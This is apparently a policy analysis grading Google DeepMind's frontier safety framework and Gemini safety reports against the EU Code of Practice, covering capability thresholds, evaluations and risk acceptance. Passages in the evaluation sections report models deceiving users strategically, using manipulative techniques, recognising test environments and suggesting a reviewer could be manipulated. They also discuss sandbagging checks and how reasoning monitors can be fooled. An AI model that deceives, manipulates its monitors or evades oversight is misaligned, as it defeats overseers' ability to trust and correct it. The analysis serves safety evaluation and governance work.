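- **Stealth and situational awareness TCL:** The model can discover and use relevant details of its own deployment, and can get around basic oversight. Without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".
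- **ML R&D acceleration CCL:** People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rates.
- **ML R&D automation CCL:** The model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable total cost.

The table below applies the three conditions to each level. The last column covers Gemini 4 Argon, the subject of Google's October 2026 safety report.

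| Level | Based on capabilities? | Measurable as published? | Unreached by Gemini 4 Argon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN TCL | Yes | Weakly: no figure for "significant" | Doubtful |
| CBRN CCL | Yes | Weakly: no figure for "severe" | Doubtful |
| Cyber CCL | Yes | Weakly: no figure for "severe" | Doubtful |
| Manipulation CCL | Yes | Weakly: no figure for "severe" or "substantially" | Apparently |
| Stealth TCL | Yes | Weakly: depends on Google's own confidence | Unclear |
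| Acceleration CCL | No: based on past use | Partly: no figure for "substantially" | Yes |
| Automation CCL | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

### A level based on past use

Six of the seven levels describe what a model can do. The acceleration CCL describes what people have already done with it.

Suppose Google trains a model that could double the speed of its AI research, but has not yet let its researchers use it. The model would not reach the acceleration CCL until they had used it for long enough to speed up progress. But a thief who stole the weights before then would get the same capabilities as one who stole them afterwards.

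The definition also depends on things other than the model. AI progress can speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more researchers, so anyone applying the definition has to separate the model's contribution from the effect of the added chips and staff. A chip shortage could hide the effect of a very capable model.

Google sensibly looks at its own progress to judge whether a model accelerates ML R&D, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that work than it does. If a model has not accelerated Google's research, that is fairly good evidence that it would not do much for anyone else's. Google has to test more conservatively for misuse, because attackers may put much more effort than Google does into drawing out a model's abilities.

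But this argument supports using progress as evidence that a model has reached the level, alongside direct tests. It does not justify making past use part of the definition. The Code lets a signatory add other metrics to a capability-based tier, but not replace the capability with them. Google could fix this by changing "has been used to accelerate" to "could accelerate".

Despite the flaw, loss of control still has a capability-based tier, because the automation CCL and the stealth TCL belong to the same domain. Both CBRN levels concern attackers, so CBRN accidents have no tier.

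### What counts as measurable

Measure 4.1 does not specify how precise a measurable tier must be. It probably does not require a number, since Measure 3.4 allows signatories to express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A fair test of measurability is whether two competent teams, given the same model and definition, would agree on whether the model had reached the level.

The automation CCL comes closest to passing, because whether a team still needs its human researchers is a yes-or-no question, and Google can compare the cost of running the model with the cost of employing them. But the word "any" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model must be able to replace every team, or that being able to replace one small team is enough. The first reading is more natural, but it sets a much higher bar.

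The acceleration CCL is harder to apply. Google gives no figure for "substantially", though it gave a doubling as an example in version 2.0. It also gives no period for "historical rates", which matters because AI progress may already have sped up. The same pace could look modest compared with last year's but dramatic compared with 2020's.

All three misuse CCLs depend on the phrase "severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model raises the probability of an attack from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the attack would cause harm *H*, the additional expected harm is:

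(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

For example, suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises its yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 20 deaths a year. Google does not make clear whether "severe scale" refers to the 10,000 deaths or the 20, and it gives no threshold for either, so two teams could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the model had reached the CCL.

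The word "additional" is clearer, because Google defines it in a footnote as harm relative to a baseline without generative AI. The availability of rival models therefore cannot bring a Gemini model below a misuse level, although Google may consider them later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

"Significant but not severe" has the same problem as "severe scale", but it needs two boundaries defined instead of one. The frontierrisk reviewer notes that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the seriousness of the harm, and that Google does not explain how they differ in practice. Both levels concern actors with low to medium resources and use reference scenarios. If a model could help such an actor carry out an attack that killed 200 people, nothing in version 3.1 shows which level it had reached. This matters because Google requires a safety case for a CCL but not for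 a TCL.

The stealth TCL has a different weakness. Whether a model reaches it depends partly on what Google can rule out, and so on how much Google knows. Two companies with identical models could reach different answers because one had tested more thoroughly or was more easily satisfied. The wording usefully puts the burden on Google to show that a model is safe, so poor testing should make the level easier to reach. But almost nothing can be ruled out completely, and Google does not indicate how much doubt is enough for a model to reach the level. The frontierrisk reviewer calls the definition "notably vague" and finds it unclear which evaluations Google would use to apply it.

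Only part of the manipulation CCL is measurable. Researchers can measure changes in belief by comparing people who talked to a model with people who did not. They would still need to know which contexts Google has identified as high-stakes, how large a change counts as substantial, and how to infer severe harm from changed beliefs.

Google turns these definitions into something it can test. The cyber work in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for instance, centres on the cost of an attack, which can be measured. A checker would still need to know how far that cost must fall to reach the CCL.

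Benchmark scores alone may not show whether a model has reached the capability level they are supposed to represent. The research group Epoch AI examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that models quickly reach the top of the publicly described benchmarks, and that the implications for real-world risk are uncertain.

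In Google's defence, the science is immature, and nobody can precisely measure the expected deaths from a future biological attack. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. But even an uncertain estimate is easier to check against a fixed threshold than against an undefined one. Google could define severe harm as a range of deaths or financial losses and still use expert judgement to decide whether a model would cause it. One of the Code's examples of a risk estimate combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Publishing such a range would not help an attacker, so omitting it is harder to justify than omitting the details of a CBRN scenario.

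As published, then, the levels are only partly measurable.

### What Google found for Gemini 4 Argon

The third condition depends on the model, so a framework can meet it for one model and fail it for the next. Google met it for cyber offence in February 2026 because the cyber CCL was a tier that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached. According to an excerpt from the model card on ConductAtlas, the model had crossed the cyber alert threshold but gave attackers less help than the CCL requires.

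Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case because Google's reported finding in October 2026 was that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs. Anyone grading this duty should copy the exact wording of the CBRN and cyber conclusions from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If Google wrote that the model "has reached" either level, the question is settled for that risk.

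The findings on ML R&D are clearer. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", so the model has not reached the acceleration CCL, which requires substantial acceleration. Google DeepMind also found that some components of AI R&D are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. The model therefore falls short of the automation CCL, which requires a model to fully automate a team's work.

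The evidence on manipulation is indirect. Google assessed the model against the manipulation CCL, but its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyber and CBRN and none on manipulation. If the model had reached the manipulation CCL, version 3.1 would have required Google to develop and test safeguards for manipulation too, so Google most likely judged the model to be below that level.

The structure of the report is less informative for the stealth TCL. Google must assess risks periodically once a model reaches this level, and the Argon report includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risks. But Google could have made that assessment as a precaution, so it does not show that the model reached the TCL.

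### Whether an unreached tier remains

Version 3.1 has no CBRN or cyber level above the current CCLs. If Gemini 4 Argon has reached those CCLs, Google has no unreached tier left for two of the four specified risks and no longer meets the third condition.

The natural reply is that "cannot rule out" does not mean "reached", and Google's definitions support this. The CBRN and cyber CCLs apply to a model that "provides" uplift, which requires a positive finding. The stealth TCL is the only one of the seven levels that a model can reach because of doubt alone, so Google evidently could have worded the CBRN and cyber CCLs the same way but did not.

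There is also a good policy reason to accept the reply. Companies should be able to act on uncertain evidence without conceding that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI recounts that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. It decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precautionary and provisional step. If a regulator treated every such statement as an admission that the model had reached the threshold, companies would have a reason to express less doubt.

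However, the reply shows only that Google may still have an unreached tier, whereas Measure 4.1 requires it to have one. Version 3.1 also makes it difficult for Google to treat the model as below the CCLs. Google automatically accepts the risk of a model only when its assessment "indicates no T/CCL is reached", so an inconclusive assessment is not enough for automatic acceptance.

The Code's requirement for a safety margin supports the same conclusion. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for the possibility that its tests missed some of the model's capabilities. Strictly, this margin applies to the acceptance decision, not to how tiers are defined. But signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It would be strange for a signatory to assume, as a precaution, that a model might have reached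 a level and then count that level as one the model has not reached.

The third condition matters most here because an unreached tier defines what a company should watch for next. Suppose Google's next model is far better at biology than Gemini 4 Argon and could help a well-funded organisation, not just a small group, build a weapon. Under version 3.1, both models would be at or near the same CCL. Google could still notice the difference in its residual risk assessment, and might well add safeguards. But it would not have decided in advance to respond differently to this new ability, and the Code does not allow a signatory to replace tiers with case-by-case judgement for a specified risk.

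Google therefore has a defensible argument on the literal wording, but it will fail once a model clearly reaches either CCL. Adding higher levels would be better than relying on that argument. The current names, such as "CBRN uplift level 1", leave room for a level 2. A second CBRN level could cover help for better-resourced actors, and a second cyber level could cover attacks that a model carries out unaided against well-defended targets. Google's framework already allows it to update its levels after a review.

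Manipulation has a single CCL and no TCL, so Google will face the same problem there as soon as it cannot show that a model is below that CCL.

Loss of control meets the condition, because Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of the ML R&D CCLs. But those two levels measure how much a model contributes to AI research. Google removed its second misalignment level in version 3.1, so it has no higher tier for the ability to evade oversight. A future model could become much better at deceiving its monitors without reaching a new level, as long as it did not also transform AI research.

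### The missing forecast

Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires a signatory's framework to include an estimate of when the signatory reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Each systemic risk that has tiers needs a separate estimate, so Google must provide at least four.

The Code lets a company give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company might forecast that one of its models will pass the next cyber tier in 6 to 15 months, or give a 30 percent chance of this within 6 months and a 70 percent chance within a year. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other providers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Under Measure 3.5, it must also use its best efforts to gather relevant information by monitoring models after release.

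METR's example framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Google's framework has no such section and gives no dates for future capabilities.

Google's alert thresholds are the nearest equivalent to the duty in Measure 1.1. But crossing one means only that a model may reach a CCL in "the foreseeable future", which is not a time range, and Google has no alert thresholds for its TCLs. The duty in Measure 1.1 also applies before a model crosses any alert threshold, so that a company can start preparing safeguards that take a long time to build.

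Google probably has what it needs to make these forecasts. It says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. To do that, it has to track the rate of progress and compare it with the distance to the next level. It can also use its own record. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026 and the latest Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October. If the reported October finding is right, in less than eight months Google went from a model below the cyber CCL to one it could not confidently place below that level.

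A forecast from February would have been informative even if it had proved wrong, because the Code requires safety margins to account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company that had expected this change to take two years, for example, would have a reason to widen its margins.

The missing upper tiers make the forecast harder to write. If Gemini 4 Argon has reached the cyber CCL, Google would have to predict when a model will exceed the top of its scale, without having defined anything above it. If Argon has not reached the CCL, no Google model has reached any cyber tier, because Google has no cyber TCL. It would then make sense to forecast when a model will reach the CCL. After October, the earliest date in that forecast would presumably be very close.

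Google has legitimate reasons not to publish precise dates, which could reveal its product plans to competitors. This is a weaker reason to withhold them from the AI Office, because the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what Google submits, and signatories recognise in the Code that information they submit about future developments may change. A wide range, or an estimate based on a survey of several companies, would also reveal little about Google's own plans. Google may have given the AI Office such forecasts privately.

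| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 4.1: Base tiers on capabilities for the four specified risks, apart from CBRN accidents | Shown |
| 4.1: Base tiers on capabilities for CBRN accidents | Not shown |
| 4.1: Make the tiers measurable | Partial |
| 4.1: Have an unreached tier for loss of control | Shown |
| 4.1: Have an unreached tier for harmful manipulation | Shown, on indirect evidence |
| 4.1: Have an unreached tier for CBRN and for cyber offence | Not shown |
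| 1.1: Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Not shown |

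## Comparing evaluations, alert thresholds and risk estimates

Google's capability levels are useful only if Google tests its models against them at the right times and the tests are sound. Measure 1.2 of the EU Code requires signatories to run light evaluations at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, and a full risk assessment at least before they place the model on the market. Commitment 3 and Appendix 3 cover the quality of the tests and the risk estimates that signatories draw from them.

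### From a new checkpoint to a response plan

Google's process usually starts when it finishes a post-training run. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer refines a model's skills and behaviour. Training produces saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. The table compares the steps Google describes in version 3.1 with the nearest duties in the Code.

| Google's step | What Google does | Nearest duty in the Code |
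|---|---|---|
| Material capability change assessment | Compares a new checkpoint with the last one it fully tested, using size, modality, general benchmark scores and similar features | Lighter-touch evaluation at a trigger point |
| Critical capability assessment | Measures how close the model is to each CCL and TCL, mainly with early warning evaluations | Model evaluations, one part of the full assessment |
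| Alert threshold | Flags a model that might reach a CCL before the next critical capability assessment | Deepening the assessment when results call for it |
| Response plan | Works out the distance to the CCL, then applies safeguards or adjusts the threshold | Mitigation and reassessment |

The Code lets a signatory define trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use, among other things. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory's framework to describe and justify them. Google describes one regular trigger, the end of a post-training run, but does not explain the choice. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro also gave the end of a pre-training run as an example, but version 3.1 does not mention it. A check at the end of pre-training is worth having because, by Google's definition, versions of the same model get their base capabilities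 mainly from one foundational training run. Someone who stole the weights before post-training would therefore already have most of what makes the model dangerous.

The Code's "full" assessment covers the whole cycle from risk identification to mitigation, so it corresponds to Google's entire risk management process. It can be confused with Google's "full" critical capability assessment, which measures what a model can do.

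After release, Google repeats the critical capability assessment for a new version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. This second condition is new since the Gemini 3 Pro report, and its wording closely follows Measure 7.6 of the Code, which governs updates to a Model Report. But the Code's grounds also include near misses, changes in how people use the model, and new evidence that the old tests were inaccurate. Suppose outside researchers publish software that lets an existing Gemini model complete cyber attacks it had failed in Google's tests. The Code requires a new assessment, but Google's rule does not, because the model has not changed. Google might notice the problem through its monitoring after release, but in that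 case it promises only that it "may" update its residual risk assessment.

The Code also requires a signatory to repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip this if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", a category explained below. Google sets no interval in version 3.1, which mentions "periodic" assessments only for models at the stealth TCL.

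### The exemption for low-risk releases

Google can skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment only if its governance function first finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. This is a reasonable safeguard because it requires Google to assume the worst about a model it has not measured.

The weak point is Google's definition of "low-risk". The glossary defines it by audience, as small, private releases restricted to particular groups or organisations, but a small audience can still receive a very dangerous model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model of that name on 30 September. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its first users were a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind programme, who received it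 without guardrails. Google published its safety report on 13 October, but it may have finished the testing before the first release and never needed the exemption. Even so, a release like this one fits the glossary's definition, although the model may have reached the cyber CCL.

The Code has no exemption for small releases. If any of the defenders were in the Union, the release could count as placing the model on the market. Google would then have had to complete the full assessment before the release.

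### The cyber alert threshold in practice

The cyber results show how an alert threshold works. Google's main test is its "key skills" benchmark, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve hidden data. The challenges cover reconnaissance, building and using tools, and avoiding detection. Google developed 50 of them with an outside company and rated 12 as hard, roughly the level of an experienced professional. Each isolates one difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

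The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the alert threshold for the cyber CCL. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, including two in which it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts counted those two because they judged that the model could probably have solved them properly.

A score of 11 out of 12 does not mean that the model succeeds 92 percent of the time. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving a challenge in *N* attempts is:

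1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that fails a task 97 percent of the time still has about a 90 percent chance of getting credit for it if given 75 attempts. This scoring is sensible for an early-warning test because many attackers can retry easily, but it overstates the danger in attacks where one failed attempt alerts the defender.

The increase from 6 to 11 also has more than one cause. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools than earlier models, including web search, and acknowledged that the results are not strictly comparable. It also attributed part of the difference to larger attempt budgets, although it lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 75 for Gemini 3 Pro.

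Crossing the threshold required Google to assess how close the model was to the CCL. By then Google had built 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Based on these preliminary results and a review by its experts, Google concluded that the model was below the CCL. It kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The score of zero is limited evidence about the cyber CCL, because the CCL concerns uplift, meaning help to an attacker, while the new challenges measured whether the model could carry out a whole attack alone. A model that completed three of four stages every time would also score zero, yet it could save a human attacker most of the work. Google's experts may have considered partial progress, but the report gives no scores for it.

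Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the same position in February 2026, above the alert threshold and below the CCL, and Google kept its mitigations active, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Gemini 4 Argon followed in October, and Google reportedly could not rule out that it had reached the cyber CCL. Google's report on Argon has separate sections on the cyber threat models, the CCL assessment and the elicitation methods. A reader could extend the comparison by checking these sections for any result on complete attacks, the number of attempts and the tools allowed, and comparing them with the 0 out of 13.

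Argon's result had larger consequences than the earlier alerts. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that it labels a model with such a result "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. The Argon report describes the Fairwind programme and includes tests of how well the model's cyber and CBRN safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Evidence of Argon's abilities also comes from outside the benchmarks. Kovacs reports Google's statement that the model found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Finding a vulnerability is only one stage of an attack, but it used to require rare expertise.

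So the alert threshold worked as Google designed it to. Google knew of the first cyber alert by November 2025 at the latest, at least eleven months before it reported on a model that might have reached the CCL. But models that solved 6 and 11 of the hard challenges received the same label. A second threshold closer to the CCL, perhaps based on partial completion of the longer attacks, would have distinguished them.

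Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google then revised its method under version 3.0 of the framework, and Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology. Google explained that the new method estimates real-world harm instead of looking mainly at capability in isolation. That is a good reason in principle, since answering biology questions is not the same as making a weapon. But Google published neither threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new method is more accurate or just less sensitive. Version 3.1 expressly allows such adjustments if a model is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable.

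### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that carry over to the real world) and reproducibility. The evidence on all three comes mainly from the Gemini 3 Pro report, which Google wrote under version 3.0.

Internal validity is strongest in the AI research tests. Google used RE-Bench, a public set of seven research engineering tasks, but left out two that needed internet access. Each score allowed the model 16 two-hour attempts at a task. Google ran 24 attempts, resampled them and published 95 percent confidence intervals. It gave no intervals for the cyber tests, which had only 12 hard challenges, so each one counts for about 8 percentage points. Google also checked transcripts from its tests of AI agents for 12 kinds of failure, such as broken tools, that could make a model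 look weaker than it is. The report doesn't mention checking that the public test questions were absent from the training data, a check the Code gives as an example of good practice.

Google's manipulation study had 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a position, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in their stated opinions and their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were more effective than the flashcards on most measures, with no statistically significant difference between the two models. Google did not report how small a difference the study could have detected, so the result does not establish that the models are equally persuasive. Signing a petition during a paid online study also involves lower stakes than the contexts in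 the manipulation CCL.

Google acknowledges that multiple-choice scores are only a rough signal of CBRN risk, because the tests cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. It therefore also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with either AI help or only the internet. Few tests come closer to measuring whether AI would help someone carry out an attack, but the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could give only indirect evidence about the newer model.

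Google also ran many of its tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, including the main CBRN evaluations and those for stealth and situational awareness. It concluded from a capability change assessment that the released version was not materially different, and ran some extra CBRN tests as a precaution. The Code allows this because it does not require signatories to repeat work that is still appropriate. But whether the earlier results apply to the released version depends on the change assessment, and Google did not publish the comparison behind it.

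Outsiders can reproduce only some of these tests. RE-Bench and the stealth tests come from published papers, but the cyber challenges are private. There are good reasons to keep them private, and the Code accepts secure disclosure to the AI Office as one way to show reproducibility. Google also gives the number of stealth tests as five in one part of the report and four in another, a small inconsistency that makes the tests harder to reproduce.

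### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. Under Appendix 3.2, a signatory's elicitation must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its own risk scenarios, and must also match how people are likely to use the model.

In version 3.1, Google writes that it will "seek to apply" suitable tools, computing power and other enhancements, which is a weaker commitment than the Code's "will at least". Google's conservative approach to misuse testing helps, but it does not replace testing the methods an attacker would use.

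For Gemini 3 Pro, Google built software that made the model plan, check its approach and correct its errors during cyber tasks. It does not report fine-tuning the model to be better at attacks. It also does not say whether testers had a version without safety training, which is part of adequate access under Appendix 3.4 where appropriate. This second omission matters most for CBRN, where Google found that the model's answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. If safety training had taught the model to leave that detail out, the finding would show that the safeguards worked, but the model's underlying knowledge would still be unknown.

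A model can also hide its abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google searched for this automatically in every domain and read transcripts by hand for AI research and misalignment. It found no sandbagging, but it did find several cases where Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one stealth test, the model's output raised the possibility that the "reviewer" was a language model it could manipulate.

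These checks work only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. By Google's measures, 99.98 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85 percent were informative about its output. But training can make this evidence less reliable. If a developer penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning them but still take them. A search of the transcripts would then make it look better behaved than it was. Google mostly avoided this with Gemini 3 Pro by computing rewards without reference to the reasoning, apart from penalties for length and some minor exceptions. Fine-tuning a model to perform well on a dangerous task is a useful second check, because it can reveal abilities that the model's reasoning does not.

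Checking for sandbagging is one duty Google has met without promising to. Version 3.1 does not mention deliberate underperformance, but the Argon report has a section on it for CBRN, so the practice has continued.

Measure 3.2 also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The nearest example in the Gemini 3 Pro report is a search of post-training outputs for anything strange. In situations that seemed impossible, the model expressed frustration, and once wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Google called the search early work. The Code requires open-ended testing for each systemic risk, but this search was general. Outside testers also did some unstructured probing.

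### People and time

Appendix 3.4 requires qualified evaluators with enough access, computing power, staff and time. A PhD or three years' relevant work experience indicates sufficient expertise. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, to design or adapt the tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results.

Google refers to subject matter experts throughout the Gemini 3 Pro report but doesn't give their qualifications or say how much time they had. Four weeks is a long time in a release schedule, which may be one reason Google tests earlier versions of a model. Testing earlier versions seems compatible with the Code if the change assessment is sound. Signatories must describe their evaluation teams' resources in the Model Report, so the AI Office should be able to check them. Google could publish the number of days its experts had without helping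 an attacker or a competitor much.

Evaluators must also test the safeguards under attack, and the more the release decision depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be (Appendix 3.3). Google commits to this in version 3.1 for models at a CCL or TCL. For Gemini 3 Pro, it described internal and external red teams that try to defeat the safeguards, but did not report how often they succeeded.

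### From test scores to estimates of risk

Estimating risk takes more than a test score. Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model how each risk could turn into harm, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a number, a position on a grid such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate".

Google's most developed risk model covers cyberattacks. It is based on the cost of each phase of past attacks and the share of that phase AI could automate. If phase *i* costs *cᵢ* and AI automates a share *aᵢ* of it at negligible cost, the attacker saves the sum of *aᵢcᵢ* over all phases. Suppose an attack costs €1 million, of which €400,000 is spent on exploiting vulnerabilities. An AI model that automates half of that phase saves the attacker €200,000, or 20 percent of the total.

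This method fits industry practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting from the worst outcomes, for instance by studying past attacks such as NotPetya, and stating assumptions about attackers, from novices to advanced groups. To turn a 20 percent saving into a probability of harm, Google would have to estimate how many more people would attempt the attack at the lower price and how often they would succeed, but it has not published these estimates.

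Google went further for CBRN by attempting internal estimates of expected harm. It called them highly uncertain, used them to decide which scenarios mattered most, and did not publish them. For AI research, it declined to model the effects quantitatively because the threats are abstract and have no historical data. The Code does not require numbers, so this is not a gap in itself, but Google would still need to give a qualitative estimate.

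The Gemini 3 Pro report contains a few such estimates. Outside testers found that the model sometimes deceived users strategically, but Google judged this "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model was poor at stealth and situational awareness. That judgement includes both a probability and a severity, which is all Measure 3.4 requires for that scenario. Outside testers also rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate" on a four-point scale, and Google found their result consistent with its own. The report contains no comparable estimate for cyber offence or manipulation.

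Google could argue that "CCL not reached" is itself a risk score, since the misuse CCLs refer to expected harm, which combines probability and severity, and the Code accepts a one-word score. But a score with only two or three possible values conveys very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro received the same score on cyber, despite the large difference in their test results. The score also describes the model before safeguards, whereas the Model Report must compare the risk with and without them. The Argon report includes a "holistic assessment" of loss-of-control risks with its own key assumptions, which is the first place for a checker to look for a fuller estimate.

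### When a signatory can do less

The Code reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model can be one released before the Code's publication, or one that has passed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that signatories know their own models well enough.

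The newer model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including in their tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

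The signatory must also leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty in these comparisons. If a model qualifies, the signatory does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly reports. It must still identify the model's risks, evaluate the model internally and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or catch up on the duties it skipped.

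Google's test for skipping a reassessment looks similar but serves a different purpose. It compares a new version with the last checkpoint that underwent a critical capability assessment. This is a good baseline because small improvements since that assessment are counted together. But Google relies mainly on general benchmarks, and running light versions of its early warning evaluations is optional. A post-training run could make a model much better at virology while barely changing its general scores. The Code avoids this problem by requiring benchmarks relevant to each risk.

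Gemini 3 Pro illustrates the difference. It solved 11 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it clearly would not count as similarly safe in that domain. The case is less clear for manipulation. The two models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people, but Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, even when nobody had told it to persuade. Under the Code, Google would have to show that this greater tendency to manipulate did not materially increase the risk. Google's own test covers only capabilities and performance, so a new version that was equally able but more inclined to manipulate might not trigger a reassessment.

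The grades below for Measures 3.1 to 3.4 and Appendices 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 cover Gemini 3 Pro and any commitment in version 3.1.

| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1.1: Describe and justify trigger points | Partial: described, not justified |
| 1.2: Run lighter evaluations during development | Stated and shown |
| 1.2: Complete the full assessment before market placement | Partial: low-risk releases may skip the capability tests |
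| 1.2: Repeat it on all the Code's grounds and every six months | Partial |
| 3.1: Gather information that does not depend on the model | Shown |
| 3.2: Include open-ended testing for each risk | Partial |
| Appendix 3.1: Ensure validity and reproducibility | Partial |
| Appendix 3.2: Match the elicitation abilities of attackers | Partial |
| Appendix 3.2: Guard against deliberate underperformance | Shown |
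| Appendix 3.3: Test safeguards under attack | Stated, and shown for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Appendix 3.4: Give qualified teams enough time | Not shown |
| 3.3: Model each specified risk | Partial: most developed for cyber |
| 3.4: Estimate probability and severity | Partial: a few qualitative estimates |

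## Comparing the rules for accepting risk and going ahead

Commitment 4 of the European Union's Code governs how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model after testing it and estimating its risks. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory describes and justifies in its framework how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then applies those criteria, with a safety margin, to each systemic risk and to the overall risk. Under Measure 4.2, it must find the risks acceptable before it develops the model further, puts it on the market or uses it.

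### Google's rules as a decision tree

In version 3.1, Google's rules for accepting risk depend on which levels a model has reached. A model that has reached several levels must satisfy the rule for each one.

1. **No CCL or TCL:** Google accepts the risk, and development and deployment can continue.
2. **A misuse CCL or TCL (CBRN, cyber or manipulation):** Before any external deployment, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level. Internal use and further development do not need this judgement.
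3. **An ML R&D CCL:** Google must find the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable before external deployment and before high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to automate AI research. Further development is exempt.
4. **The stealth and situational awareness TCL:** Google must find the remaining risk of significant harm acceptable before external or high-risk internal deployment. Alternatively, it can find that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make misalignment dangerous. Further development is exempt.

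A model that has reached any level must also pass a security test, which applies to development and all internal use as well. Google can meet this test by protecting the weights at the security level it recommends for that CCL, by judging the existing protection adequate on other grounds, or by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google recommends no security level for the two TCLs, so only the last two options apply to them.

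The tree ends at deployment. If a risk becomes unacceptable after release, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The signatory must also act when it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Google's response plans for models at an alert threshold match this duty to act early well, but version 3.1 does not mention withdrawing or recalling a model.

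### What counts as acceptable

Google justifies the first rule by arguing that a model below every Critical Capability Level should lack the ability to contribute substantially to serious harm. For the other rules, it lists considerations such as how well the safeguards work and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It does not indicate how much risk is too much.

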